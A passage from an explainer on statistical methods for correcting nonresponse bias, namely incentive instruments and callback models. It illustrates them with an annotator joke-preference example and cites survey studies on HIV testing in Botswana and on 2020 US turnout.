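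The developer has to assume more to get a single estimate from a milder incentive. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable*, count six unknowns for a binary label and a binary instrument, but the records supply only five independent equations. They remove one unknown by assuming that the instrument multiplies the odds of responding by the same factor whatever the label is. In the example, the bonus multiplies the odds by 6 for both labels, and 50% is the only share that fits.

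This assumption is easy to doubt, because the bonus might well raise the odds of answering more for people who are embarrassed by their answer than for people who would mostly have answered anyway. The same table would result if the true share were 45% and the bonus multiplied those odds by 10 for people who prefer the cruel joke and by 2.6 for the others.

Sun and colleagues applied their method to an HIV survey of 4,997 adults in Botswana, 81% of whom had test results. The organisers had assigned interviewers at random, so an interviewer's gender, age and experience could affect whether people agreed to a test but not whether they were infected. Of those tested, 21.4% were infected. Three versions of the method gave corrected estimates between 24.1% and 26.0%. Their confidence intervals were much wider, with one running from 17.4% to 34.2%, compared with 20.2% to 22.7% for the uncorrected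 figure. Only one version gave significant evidence that infected people refused more often.

Incentives can work well when they have a strong effect. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) studied a labour market survey with randomised payments and checked the results against administrative records for the full population. The records showed large differences between people who took part and people who didn't. A model based on the incentives gave narrower and more accurate ranges than other methods.

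With annotators, the main cost is the bonus, and the main danger is that paying per label encourages careless labeling. The developer could check for this by including some pairs with an obvious winner and comparing how often each group labels them correctly.

### Asking more than once

A reminder is easy to send, and the answers it prompts give some indication of what the people who still don't answer think. Suppose the developer asks all 400 people who skipped to reconsider. Sixty now choose the cruel joke, 60 choose the mild one and 280 still don't answer.

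These late answers split evenly. If they are typical of everyone who skipped, 200 of the 400 would prefer the cruel joke, and the overall share would be 40%. But if people who prefer the cruel joke are still more reluctant to answer, the 280 who remain silent must prefer it more often than the 120 who answered late.

*A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data* (2021) makes this precise with the assumption that the label has the same effect on the odds of responding to the first and second requests. Let N be the number of first-time skippers who prefer the cruel joke. The odds of answering the first request were 400 / (400 − N) for people who prefer the mild joke and 200 / N for the others. For the second request they were 60 / (340 − N) and 60 / (N − 60). Dividing one by the other for each request, and setting the results equal, gives

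2N / (400 − N) = (N − 60) / (340 − N).

The only solution is N = 300, which makes both ratios 6 and the true share 50%. Support for the cruel joke is 33% among people who answered at once, 50% among those who answered after a reminder and 86% among those who never answered.

*Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a mail survey about the 2020 US presidential election. Of 3,892 people, 1,312 replied to the first invitation, 495 to the second, and 2,085 never replied. Reported turnout in the full survey was 87.9% among first-round respondents and 81.9% among second-round respondents. Official figures imply that turnout was 42.4% among people who never replied.

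| Method | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| Respondents only | 86.2% |
| Treating nonrespondents like the late respondents | 84.2% |
| Assuming turnout is missing at random given demographics and survey design | 80.6% |
| Assuming a stable effect of voting on response | 66.5% |
| Official turnout | 66.4% |

The near-perfect match is partly luck, since the 95% confidence interval for the 66.5% estimate runs from 54.8% to 78.1%, and other versions of the method gave figures between 61% and 73%. Still, few studies of missing data can check their estimates against an official count, and the methods that ignored the effect of voting on response missed that count by at least 14 points.

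Li and colleagues stress that the data can't confirm the assumption of a stable effect. That assumption fails if circumstances change between requests, or if many people always answer the first one. When they let the effect differ moderately between the two requests, the estimates stayed below the raw 86.2%. In the joke example, if the preferred joke mattered only half as much to the odds ratio the second time, the same records would imply a true share of 40%, because the late answers would be typical of the people who skipped.

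The same survey also randomized some features of its design, such as whether a cash payment was visible in the envelope. These features were only weakly related to whether people responded, so they would have been poor instruments. The payment also seemed to increase response more among men than among women, so a bonus may not affect all annotators equally.

*Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2024) uses the number of requests a person has received as an instrument. Comparing results after one request and after two gives the average answer of the people who needed exactly two. A further assumption extends the trend to people who never answer. In data constructed to match a Norwegian survey, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true average for five of six questions, while the respondents' averages were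 significantly wrong for all six.

Harris and colleagues also warn that late respondents may answer with little effort. Their method would then correct for who responds but not for careless answers. The 120 late answers about the jokes split 60 to 60, which random clicking would also produce. The developer could use the questionnaire to distinguish real preferences from random clicking. If the late answers reflect real preferences and exclusion holds, 80% of the votes for the cruel joke and 30% of the votes for the mild one should come from fans of dark humour. Under random clicking, the two percentages would be about the same.
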